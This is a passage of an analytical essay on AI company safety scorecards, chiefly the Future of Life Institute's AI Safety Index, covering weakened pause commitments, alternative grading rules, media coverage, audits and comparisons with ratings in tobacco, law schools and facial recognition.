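Three other leading companies have also weakened their commitments, according to FLI's evidence sheets:

| Company | Earlier commitment | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a model only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower | Stop developing a model at the "critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
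| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | A hold became something its response "may involve", then disappeared from the framework |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" threshold and withhold release at the "high" one | Develop or release with safeguards |

OpenAI's exception is narrower than it looks in the table. The company must publicly acknowledge using it, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than the rival.

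One of FLI's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The dates only partly support this view. Meta's new framework came out six weeks after Anthropic's, but OpenAI had added its exception in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Anthropic therefore did not start the retreat, though it may have made it easier for other companies to join.

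Conditional promises can work if everyone makes them and can check that the others are keeping them. If two companies each promise to pause whenever the other does, both may pause, or both may carry on without breaking their promises. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of a slowdown or pause. According to FLI, each made it conditional on other companies stopping at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and none offered to go first. FLI's panel wants companies to restore promises that do not depend on competitors. An abolitionist might prefer a law, since no company would then have to go first.

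There was little penalty for any of this in the index. Anthropic kept the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-, and its overall score barely moved. FLI's reviewers condemned the retreat in their comments, and it may have kept Anthropic from getting a higher grade. But FLI's descriptions of the safety framework grades, from A to F, cover risk identification, thresholds, safeguards and governance, and none of them requires a company to be willing to stop.

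Meta is the clearest example of a company rewarded for improving despite a serious step back. In April 2026 it replaced its only firm promise to halt development, and in July it rose from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers raised its grade because it had tested its models more thoroughly and its new framework covered loss of control for the first time. They still gave it an F for existential safety, but the overall grade is an average, so it could rise anyway.

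### "Relatively modest effort"

A reformist can reasonably approve of FLI presenting its advice as a way to raise scores "with relatively modest effort". If a company with an F can protect its staff from retaliation by adopting a policy that its rivals have already written, graders should tell it so. The company is more likely to act if the task looks manageable. Even someone who wants all nine companies to stop should want their employees to be able to safely report what they see in the meantime.

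An abolitionist can object that FLI is telling companies how to look better without becoming much less dangerous. For example, if Mistral, which came last, published a framework and governance rules good enough to match Meta's C- and D+ in those two domains, its score would rise from 0.33 to at most about 0.83. That would move Mistral from a failing grade to a D-, although it would still have no strategy for controlling advanced AI.

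"Modest effort" is also a poor description of some of FLI's advice. Mistral could write a framework in a few months, but FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic is to restore its pause commitment. That would be quick to write, but Anthropic could lose its lead if it ever had to keep the commitment. Telling companies that the most important change needs only modest effort makes the problem sound much smaller than FLI's own reviewers think it is. FLI could keep the useful part of its advice by listing easy repairs separately from the changes that would make frontier development acceptable, and by stating plainly that a company can complete the first list and still be unacceptable.

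### Capping the total

Graders could also change how they calculate the total. Under a veto rule, the overall grade could be no higher than the grade for existential safety:

capped total = the lower of (average of the six domains, existential-safety grade)

The 2024 rubric suggests a milder alternative. It advises against a single overall grade because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else "would not be praiseworthy". If graders want an overall grade anyway, it suggests multiplying the scores for its three categories of criteria, so that a zero in any category makes the total zero. The formula also gives each category a weight, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they change every company's total by the same factor. A grader who wanted one category to count for more would have to raise its score to a higher power.

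The same idea works with FLI's six domains. Multiplying a company's six grades and taking the sixth root puts the result back on the usual scale. For Anthropic that gives:

(2.3 × 2.7 × 2.7 × 1.3 × 3.0 × 3.3)^(1/6) ≈ 2.45

Applied to the published letters from July 2026, the three rules give:

| Company | FLI's average | Multiplied | Capped at existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
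| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | F | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Multiplication hardly affects the leaders, because a D+ lowers the result only a little, while a zero lowers it severely. The cap has a larger effect, because it leaves Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place with a D+. No company can then be called the single best, and the top grade is clearly not a comfortable pass.

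The cap also changes what a company gains by improving. Under FLI's average, Anthropic gains as much by improving in information sharing as by improving equally in existential safety. Under the cap, moving from a D+ to a C- in existential safety raises its total to a C-, and better information sharing doesn't change it. If Anthropic reached a B in existential safety, the cap would no longer lower its total.

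But six companies would be tied at F. Suppose Z.ai published a framework good enough for a C. Its average would rise from 0.88 to about 1.10, which without the cap would raise its overall grade from a D- to a D. With the cap, it would stay at F even if it also tested its models properly and protected its whistleblowers. Those changes could prevent real harm, but companies would no longer have a better grade as a reason to make them, and this loss of encouragement would be greatest for the companies furthest behind.

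They could raise the F by improving on existential safety, but perhaps without making the changes the rule is meant to encourage. The top three companies earned their higher grades there through research and support for outside researchers, not through a strategy. Meta might therefore raise its cap by publishing more papers, without having a plan to control what it builds. If the reviewers gave an F to every company without a credible strategy, as FLI's written standard implies, all nine would fail. An abolitionist might think that was the right result, but the total grade would then give no company an incentive to improve.

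### A pass/fail floor

A floor replaces the total score with a pass or fail against a minimum standard. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026, describes what a model's protections against dangerous misuse should withstand. It relies entirely on defences that other developers already use, so a company that fails can't claim that the standard is technically impossible. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a pass before they buy a system, which would give companies a stronger reason to comply than a ranking does.

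A pass/fail minimum suits misuse risks, where the weakest company matters most. It also avoids the problem with averaging scores, since good documentation can't make up for a missing safeguard. But "pass" sounds more like permission to build than "C+" does. FAR.AI warns that "clearing the bar does not certify a model as secure", but companies might leave out that warning when they advertise a pass.

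A floor built from current practice can also fall when practice gets worse. In late 2023, a grader setting minimum commitments this way could have included a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, since Anthropic had made one. By late 2026, a grader looking to the same company would have to leave that promise out. FAR.AI plans to raise its standard as attacks and defences develop, which should work as long as the best companies keep improving but would not help if they all weakened their protections together.

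A grader can avoid this by basing the floor on what safety requires. FLI's standard for a B in existential safety is already suitable, because it requires a strategy "likely to prevent catastrophic risks". If that were the minimum, none of the nine companies would pass. The floor would also share the veto rule's drawback that a failing company gains nothing from a small improvement.

Graders could reduce that problem by publishing the verdict separately from the progress. Meta's entry for July 2026 could have read "fail", followed by a note that it had tested its models more thoroughly and abandoned its promise to stop. Meta would get public credit for the testing without getting a higher overall grade in the year it gave up the promise.

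## Whether published grades raise or lower AI companies' standing

The third and fourth steps in the case against scorecards are that employees, investors, legislators and the public believe what the grades convey, and that this raises the companies' standing and makes a halt less likely. Nobody appears to have measured either effect for AI companies. The evidence is indirect and comes from press coverage, the behaviour of companies and their customers, and campaigners who use the grades to argue for new laws.

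### What the headlines led with

Most people who hear about the AI Safety Index probably hear about it from the news. Nine articles, two on the December 2025 edition and seven on the July 2026 edition, give a small sample of the coverage:

| What the headline leads with | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's failings | 1 | 6 |
| The lowest-graded companies | 1 | 0 |
| The top-ranked company | 0 | 1 |

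The sample is not random. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists eleven outlets that featured the December edition, including *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and *Nature*, and most of the eleven are not in the sample.

The Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) and the public-radio programme Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) are typical of the first row. Axios and eWeek also led with the industry's failings. The other three headlines in that row probably belong to a single story by the news agency AFP, which Digital Journal ran in English and Estado de Minas ran in Portuguese as *Indústria global de IA não atende padrões de segurança, alerta relatório* (2026). La Nación's *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026) has nearly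 the same headline in Spanish and an AFP photograph. Counting those three as one leaves seven stories, five of which led with general failure.

The other two of the nine headlines didn't praise anyone either. Kulp's named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades possible for existential safety. Krishan's was the only one of the nine to lead with the top-graded company, but it put "Safest" in quotation marks and linked the company to the deaths of schoolgirls.

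FLI's own publicity has given the ranking more prominence than these journalists did. The headline of Hardin's announcement of the July 2025 edition began with Google DeepMind falling behind OpenAI, and only then mentioned that every company was falling short. FLI changed the order that December, when *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) put the industry's shortcomings first and the growing lead of the "top performers" last. But in July 2026 the first key finding on FLI's web page was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top". FLI could easily move that finding further down.

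The headlines are evidence against the idea that scorecards make the industry look good, since someone who only glanced at them would mostly have learned that AI companies were failing at safety. Someone who read one line further might have come away with a different impression, because Digital Journal's summary of the AFP story begins with Anthropic's top score.

An abolitionist could still object to the bad headlines. Reporting that companies "fail to meet global standards" suggests that suitable standards exist and that a better-run company would meet them. This criticizes the companies' performance but leaves open whether anyone should be building these systems. The Inquirer came closer to the abolitionist objection when it wrote below its headline that companies were racing to develop superintelligence and that none had a robust strategy for controlling it. Nobody asked readers how they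 understood the coverage.

### Do companies advertise their grades?

If a high rank improved a company's standing, the top-ranked company would have a reason to publicise it. Anthropic, which ranked highest, does not seem to have done so, and there is no clear example of any other company using its FLI grade in marketing, sales, lobbying or a financial filing. This is weak evidence that high grades don't improve a company's standing, because sales pitches and lobbying mostly happen in private.

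Anthropic could naturally have mentioned the ranking in some of its public documents. Its home page advertises "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" without citing an outside source. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, promises concrete proof of progress because she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The foreword then describes protein design, help with an Ebola outbreak and the discovery of software flaws, but does not cite a safety grade. On the web page that introduces the report, Amodei writes that building AI safely "isn't a niche concern or a competitive differentiator". She probably means that every developer should do it, but Anthropic uses safety to sell products on its home page.

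Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, gave investors a more detailed account of the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) picked out ten main points from the filing, none of which concerns a safety grade. The long filing could still mention one in passing, but a grade was evidently not a prominent part of the company's case to investors.

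The filing did contain a safety warning much more alarming than a C+. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors may have treated the warning as a formality. They then bought more than $81 billion of shares. Investors who bought shares after such a warning probably didn't rely much on a nonprofit's ranking, whether it reassured or worried them.

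Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down the danger in the filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly, and that it wanted to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". If so, Anthropic was seeking legitimacy by seeming familiar, without the help of a scorecard. FLI's table would be awkward to use for that purpose because it gives Anthropic a D+ for its readiness to prevent human extinction, something normal companies are not graded on.

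Others have started to present the grades as buying advice. A post on Enterprise DNA's website recommended the index to business leaders deciding "which AI vendors to trust". eWeek was more careful, and warned that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. It considered the index more useful for comparing how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking products, and advised buyers to ask suppliers for current test results, incident procedures and explanations of any change in their safety commitments.

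Neither article names a business that chose a supplier because of its grade, but they do show how easily buyers can use a harsh assessment of an industry as a purchasing guide. FLI's reviewers found that no leading company had a credible plan to control the systems it was building. A month later, eWeek was helping procurement teams ask the same companies better questions. Those questions could make a purchase safer, but a buyer who asks which supplier to trust has usually already decided to buy from one of them, and abolitionists expect scorecards to encourage that attitude.

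### The warning about "safer than alternatives"

The 2026 index warns of safetywashing, in which companies sell their products as "safer than alternatives" though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The warning came from one FLI reviewer's complaint that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and did not discuss how they had chosen which risks to cover. The reviewer called this focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". FLI's staff added that such narrowness leaves companies open to the charge of safetywashing.

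A company's claim to be safer than its rivals can be true but misleading. Suppose it tests its model for help with biological weapons and hacking, does better than its rivals on both, and advertises the result. Customers may conclude that the model is safer in general, although the tests did not cover loss of control. For the flagship models it graded, FLI found that no company had run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none of the companies had a truly independent review of their safety tests, so even a narrow claim to be safer usually rests on the company's own testing.

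The warning names no company and cites no advertisement, so it is more an expert's suspicion than a documented case. It also applies to the index itself. FLI ranks Anthropic above OpenAI overall, although both have the same grade for existential safety. A salesperson could truthfully say that independent experts ranked Anthropic above OpenAI on safety and still mislead a customer who was mainly worried about extinction. FLI could make this harder by stating beside the ranking that the leading companies barely differ on the worst risks.

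### How companies respond to poor grades

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, disputed the standard, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral's customers decide how to adapt its models and can add the safety controls they need. The company also called it a danger in its own right to have "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else, and presented open models as a check on that power.

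The objection is a fair criticism of part of the index. One of FLI's indicators is whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once they have their own copy. But Mistral also received an F for having no safety framework, and another for governance. A company can publish a framework and protect whistleblowers however it distributes its models. xAI, whose leading models were closed, also failed. Krishan noted that the top four companies were all American firms with closed models, but both FLI representatives he interviewed cautioned against concluding that openness explained the low grades.

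Mistral's answer matters for the legitimation argument because the company appealed to the danger of concentrated power instead of trying to show that it was safe by FLI's standard. A poor grade can therefore start an argument about what a good AI company is, in which the company presents itself as the defender of the public. Some readers will find that argument more persuasive than the grades.

Companies can also discount the grades because of who awards them. Axios reported that FLI had long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members shared its concerns. This context is useful, and it gives readers who like the companies a reason to dismiss an F.

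FLI's chair, MIT professor Max Tegmark, sees signs that companies take the index seriously. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half the companies had answered it. "It shows that they care," he said. Seven months earlier, he had told Kulp that the industry was paying more attention, citing Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement.

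Tegmark is well placed to hear about such discussions, but he also has an interest in the index's success. The number of companies answering its survey stayed at five between the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, and the July 2026 edition, which covered nine, because Meta joined and xAI dropped out. If companies do care about their grades, that is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Reformists think concern about reputation will make companies safer, and abolitionists think companies care because a better grade would help them continue developing frontier AI.

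### The QuitGPT boycott

The best evidence that comparisons between AI companies influence customers is QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. *Is any AI safe from your boycott?*, an article in Felix, a student newspaper at Imperial College London, describes how the campaign grew in early 2026 after reports that the American immigration agency ICE was using ChatGPT in its deportation campaign, and that OpenAI's president had given $25 million to President Trump's main fundraising body. In March OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology in classified operations, which critics feared would contribute to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly added safeguards to the deal, but admitted to staff that the company had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

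Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, citing the same two dangers. The Trump administration then declared it a supply-chain risk to national security, a label no American company had received before. After OpenAI signed its deal, Anthropic's Claude app rose to first place in Apple's App Store. The campaign estimated that 4 million people had "taken action" in the boycott.

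Felix also polled its followers on Instagram. Two-thirds of respondents said they had left ChatGPT because of the Pentagon deal. Of those who left, two-thirds switched to Claude (about 44% of all respondents), 19% to Google's Gemini, 4% to Perplexity and 10% to other providers.

These figures are rough. The 4 million comes from the campaign itself and does not show what action people took. Felix does not report how many people answered its poll, and the readers of a London student newspaper are not typical customers. The App Store position is better evidence of a real movement, although it shows only that Claude was ahead of other apps for a time.

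The boycott was a reaction to a Pentagon contract and the politics around it, which are much easier to understand than an average of six domain scores. Anthropic had already come first in FLI's December 2025 index, but none of the grievances that Felix lists concerns a safety grade. The episode supports the general claim that people act on a judgement that one AI company is better than another, but it provides little evidence about whether a C+ would have the same effect.

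The boycott also resembles what abolitionists fear, because anger at one company brought customers to another. None of the switchers in Felix's poll reported giving up AI altogether, but the poll counted only where switchers went, so it cannot show how many people quit. If most boycotters behaved like Felix's readers, their protest moved customers between AI companies without reducing demand by much. A company with a better reputation gained users while building systems as powerful as its rival's.

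However, the Felix article also questions whether Anthropic is really the safe alternative it claims to be, and describes the alarm over its Mythos model's skill at finding security flaws. Two months later, FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic's own military work. Anthropic gained customers from the comparison with OpenAI, but it also came under more of the kind of scrutiny that had just helped it.

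### Poor grades as an argument for law

Some people expect grades to lower the industry's standing. If experts keep finding that every company fails at the most important task, the public may conclude that companies cannot regulate themselves. FLI uses its results to make this argument. Sabina Nong, the FLI researcher who led evidence collection for the July 2026 edition, told Krishan that corporate self-governance was "just in itself inadequate". Tegmark said in the same interview that the only workable solution was binding safety standards for everyone. In the index's conclusion, FLI's reviewers argued that the credibility of AI safety could no longer rest on self-governance and urged governments to rigorously enforce new laws in Illinois and the European Union.

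Journalists have drawn similar lessons. Axios interpreted the July findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. Here & Now's headline blamed the weakened commitments on companies being "left to self-police". In the sample, people used grades to criticize the industry's preferred way of governing itself more often than to praise a company.

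But someone whom the grades persuade that AI companies can't regulate themselves may still be content for frontier development to continue under a regulator. The stricter the proposed law, the closer the argument for regulation comes to one for abolition. Tegmark told Kulp that he wanted something like "an FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines. Companies would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it.

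Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, asked in Cumming's release for proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compared to the requirements for nuclear reactors. He said that companies instead admitted the risk could be "one in ten, one in five, even one in three". The lowest of those figures is ten million times his limit, although the companies may not have meant them as annual risks. No company could currently meet Russell's standard. A law that applied it to development as well as sales would stop frontier development until someone showed that it was safe, which is what many abolitionists want.

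Cumming directly connected the grades to prohibition. The release reports that no company had a robust strategy for controlling superintelligence, then immediately mentions that the chief executive of Z.ai, one of the graded companies, had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it was controllable and had public support. A reader of that paragraph would find it hard to take the grades as permission to build.

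These statements show how campaigners use grades, but none comes from a legislator who cites the index as a reason for supporting a law, so they are not evidence that the grades changed any votes. FLI was already calling for a pause in 2023, before it had graded any company, so it would probably be campaigning for binding rules even without the grades. The grades give it regular news coverage and a simple way to describe the problem. It is unclear whether this makes a halt more likely, because the people who could bring one about have not said how they view the grades.

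### Auditors and embedded evaluators

A grade from a campaigning nonprofit has no official authority, so it may legitimise a company less than scrutiny that looks like state supervision. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so each company could announce that it had an outside auditor before they existed.

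FLI gave xAI an F and Anthropic a C+, but under this agreement xAI's owner and Anthropic can both describe themselves as audited companies working with the government. That description is more useful to them with customers and legislators than either grade. It also makes AI development look like banking or food production, which people assume officials have checked.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of the testing nonprofit METR had access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, and compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations that let OpenAI redact confidential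 information and ask for a delay in publication.

Comparing METR to bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stricter than it is. Bank examiners work for a government that can punish or close a bank, while METR is a nonprofit working at Anthropic's invitation. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. An abolitionist could reasonably suspect that evaluators make the company look supervised without changing its plans.

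Auditors with internal access can still criticize a company. In November 2026, METR used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. FLI's reviewers could not have established this, because they depend mostly on public documents. FLI also wants this kind of scrutiny. Its reviewers marked Anthropic down for having "no independent audit" and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. People who oppose grades because they might reassure the public have more reason to worry about audits, but giving up audits would also lose more information.

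These arrangements are too new for anyone to know how they affect the companies' standing. For an abolitionist, the most important detail is what happens after a bad report. If a company had to stop building until it passed, an audit would work much like the conditional ban that many abolitionists support. If it only had to publish the findings, it could keep building and tell the public it had been audited.

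## What ratings did in other disputed industries

AI scorecards are about two years old, and nobody has measured how they affect the companies' standing. Other industries have had published ratings for much longer, and researchers have measured how some of the rated organisations responded. Tobacco, facial recognition and animal farming also have opponents who want to end the activity and distrust rankings, audits or labels that seem to improve it. Each case differs from frontier AI in ways that limit what it can show.

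### Polluters and law schools

Much of the research on rated firms concerns KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that rated companies' environmental and social records for investors. Chatterji and Toffel (*How firms respond to being rated*, 2010) used KLD's expansion of its coverage as a natural experiment. The newly rated firms had not volunteered, so changes in their behaviour are better evidence of the effect of ratings than if only the keenest firms had signed up.

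Chatterji and Toffel followed several hundred firms. Those with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than firms with better ratings or none. Firms that could improve cheaply and those with more to gain from improving responded most. This supports both sides of the argument about a race to the top, because poor ratings changed behaviour, but mostly where change cost little.

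Good ratings may have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that firms KLD rated favourably in the early 1990s performed worse afterwards. If both findings hold, ratings push companies towards the middle, which helps most when the worst performers do most of the damage. With AI, the greatest danger may come from the highest-rated companies, because they build the most capable systems.

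Ratings can also affect companies that nobody has rated. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes a study in which Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley tracked how many pounds of toxic emissions companies released each year. They compared firms that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 with firms that stayed unrated. Firms responded to being rated, whatever rating they received. Unrated firms also changed as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries. Their managers may have expected KLD to rate them next.

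That finding complicates one argument about the AI Safety Index. Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks although FLI hadn't graded them, but they may have done so partly because they expected outsiders to compare them with their graded competitors. That can't be the whole explanation, because companies were already promising frameworks before the first index.

Ratings may also fail to identify the right companies. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel examined KLD's environmental ratings, which listed "concerns" that counted against a firm and "strengths" that counted in its favour. The concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, and firms with more of them had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations, so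 investors who chose firms for their environmental strengths were not reliably choosing cleaner ones. AI scorecards might have a similar weakness, since published policies and research papers resemble strengths, while serious incidents and abandoned promises resemble concerns.

The comparison with AI is limited because researchers can't count the catastrophes a company has prevented the way they can count pounds of toxic chemicals. Also, few of the investors who used KLD's ratings wanted to close down the chemical industry. These studies are therefore evidence about how ratings affect companies' conduct, but they leave open how ratings affect the public's belief in an industry's right to exist.

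Law schools show how a ranking can change organisations when it matters a great deal to them. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on interviews with law school administrators and professors to describe two ways in which the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings changed American law schools. One was a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a small and perhaps accidental difference in rank attracted stronger applicants to the higher-ranked school and so became a real difference. The other was commensuration, the conversion of many different qualities into a single number, which drew attention to whatever the number included and away from everything else.

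Law schools responded to rankings by moving money and staff towards what the rankings measured. Some spent more of their scholarship budget on applicants with high test scores, or placed students with lower scores in part-time programmes that the ranking left out. *Rating the Rankings* (Contexts, 2009) explained that one school could rise only if another fell, which encouraged schools to improve their numbers "regardless of the educational merit". The rankings also created an authoritative public definition of a law school's status.

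AI companies could respond in the same way. A company that ranked first might attract more safety researchers, publish more papers and so earn a better existential-safety grade the next year, without finding a way to control its systems. Abolitionists have particular reason to worry about rankings publicly defining status, because a ranking that defined a "responsible AI company" would leave no obvious place for a company that declined to build frontier AI.

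But many law school applicants consult the rankings when choosing a school, so a school can lose students and money if its rank falls. AI companies have much less reason to fear FLI's index, and hardly any to game it, unless customers or recruits begin to rely on it. Applicants also take for granted that law schools should exist, whereas abolitionists dispute whether AI companies should.

### An index of cigarette companies

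The Tobacco Transformation Index is a closer precedent. It ranked the world's 15 largest tobacco companies, which together sold about 90% of tobacco products by volume. According to its *Index Methodology*, the index aimed to speed up the industry's move away from high-risk products such as cigarettes. In every country where they operated, companies were supposed to offer existing users less harmful alternatives and keep those alternatives away from everyone else, especially the young. The first edition came out in 2020 and the second in 2022.

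A non-profit called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World created and funded the index. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s Tobacco Transformation Index*, a critique by tobacco-control researchers, traces the foundation's money to Philip Morris International, which makes Marlboro cigarettes. The company gave $80 million in 2017, the first of twelve planned annual payments totalling $960 million. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* records that the foundation announced in September 2023 that the agreement was ending, and that it changed its name the following May. Its tax returns up to then showed no other funder.

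The Guardian Nigeria's *Tobacco Transformation Index Finds Most of the 15 Largest Tobacco Companies* reported that in 2019, 13 of the 15 companies earned at least 95% of their net sales from high-risk products. Swedish Match, which had sold its cigarette business in 1999, ranked first. Reduced-risk products made up 44% of its net sales, compared with 19% at Philip Morris International. In 2022, Tobacco Reporter's *Transformation Index Finds ‘Differentiated’ THR Progress* described limited progress, with high-risk products that users burn still making up about 95% of the volume sold.

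Public-health researchers opposed the index anyway. Their most obvious objection was that Philip Morris International had paid for a ranking in which it finished near the top. The foundation had also promised not to consult industry employees about how it made the index, but the market-research firm that designed the index let companies comment at every stage. The three companies that supplied extra data in follow-up calls took the first three places.

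Other objections would have applied regardless of who paid for the ranking. The six companies with publicly traded shares took the top six places because points for research spending and for following standard corporate reporting frameworks made up for their poor scores on how many high-risk products they sold. FLI's averaging rule creates the same problem by letting high scores in some areas offset low scores in others.

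The index's scoring of sales made this worse. Within that category, the volume of high-risk products counted for 5%, while the ratio of reduced-risk to high-risk sales counted for 45%. Suppose a company sells 100 billion cigarettes one year, and the next year sells the same number plus 25 billion units of a less harmful product. The less harmful product now makes up a fifth of its sales, which improves the ratio. If the new customers were previously non-smokers, the company gets a better score even though it has done more harm.

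The objection most relevant to AI was that the index gave the industry legitimacy. Tobacco Tactics concluded that it "legitimises tobacco companies’ efforts to portray themselves as responsible corporate citizens". A leaked plan from 2014 is evidence that at least one company wanted this. In it, Philip Morris International proposed using arguments about harm reduction to fight the industry's "denormalization" and to make itself a "trusted and indispensable partner". Tobacco control had relied heavily on keeping the industry away from health policy, and governments are supposed to protect their policies from it under an international treaty. An index built on "constructive engagement" with the companies worked against this approach.

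The foundation claimed, in a description quoted by Planet of the Vapes (2020), that its bylaws and its agreement with Philip Morris International kept it free of the company's influence. It also argued that tobacco companies could not use the index for promotion if it ranked them from "bad" to "less bad". Its president, Derek Yach, said that banks and pension funds held 85% of the investment in publicly traded tobacco companies and could push the companies' managers towards measures that improved health. Someone who smokes and can't stop may well benefit from a less harmful product, even if the seller's motive is profit.

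The "less bad" label was a weak safeguard because investors can still prefer the least bad company, and Yach's plan depended on their doing so. The index's own advisory panel called the index "a nuanced scorecard and benchmark". Rossel (2020) wrote in *Encouraging Transformation* that a good score "could help tobacco companies attract new investors". The foundation saw that investment as the reward for selling fewer cigarettes, but anyone trying to make the whole industry unacceptable to investors would see it as the harm. The plan also had little to offer on private and state-owned companies, which made up more than half of the companies in the index's first edition.

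None of this shows that the index raised the companies' standing. The leaked plan is good evidence of what Philip Morris International wanted, but it predates the index by six years. The index seems to have failed completely with some audiences. The Turkish government cancelled one consultation event, and the organisers called off another in Thailand when few people wanted to attend and academics were reportedly planning a boycott. The funding that made critics suspicious probably also made the index less reassuring to people in public health. If so, a ranking from an independent critic such as FLI could give companies more legitimacy than one from an industry-funded foundation, even though FLI does not want to do so.

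Opponents of tobacco also had proven alternatives. Researchers credited smoking restrictions, taxes and similar measures between 2007 and 2014 with preventing about 22 million projected deaths, so a campaigner could argue that the index distracted governments from those measures. AI abolitionists have no comparable record because no government has yet tried halting development. Smokers can also switch to a less harmful source of nicotine, but nobody has shown how to build a superintelligence that is reliably less dangerous.

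### Auditing facial recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was an audit that put pressure on named companies in much the way that FLI hopes to. It tested three commercial systems that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to get a reasonable balance of men and women with darker and lighter skin.

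On the whole set, the systems were right between 88% and 94% of the time, and a company could have quoted such a figure to show that its product was ready to sell. The averages hid very different results for different people. In 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on newer versions of the same products:

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for the best-classified group, 2017 | Gap between worst and best groups, 2018 |
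|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |

All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit did not cover. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the system from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%.

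The difference between the audited and unaudited companies suggests that public criticism worked, but the study does not prove it, as a commentary in Communications of the ACM pointed out. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved, from a worse starting point. Companies were also updating their products for other reasons. But after the audit, Microsoft described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing to make its software work equally well for different skin tones and genders. The audit therefore probably affected at least what Microsoft fixed and when.

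The companies seem to have fixed only what outsiders had measured. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), a further audit, tested several tasks on photographs of 80 celebrities. For guessing gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was now no more than half a percentage point at Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been publicly audited on that task. For guessing age, which had received less attention, the gap was about 29 points at each company. Clarifai, which was new to these audits, had a gap of 19 points on gender. An AI company could similarly improve on the 37 topics that FLI examines and neglect a danger outside them.

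### The objection to making it work

In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, written six months before *Gender Shades* came out, the software developer Hassein (2017) objected to the goal of such improvements. Hassein, who wants to abolish police and prisons, agreed that software often failed to recognise Black people's faces, but asked whose interests fixing this would serve. Half of all American adults were already in a police facial-recognition database, and he expected the police to use any improvement against Black communities. Software that failed to recognise people gave them some temporary protection.

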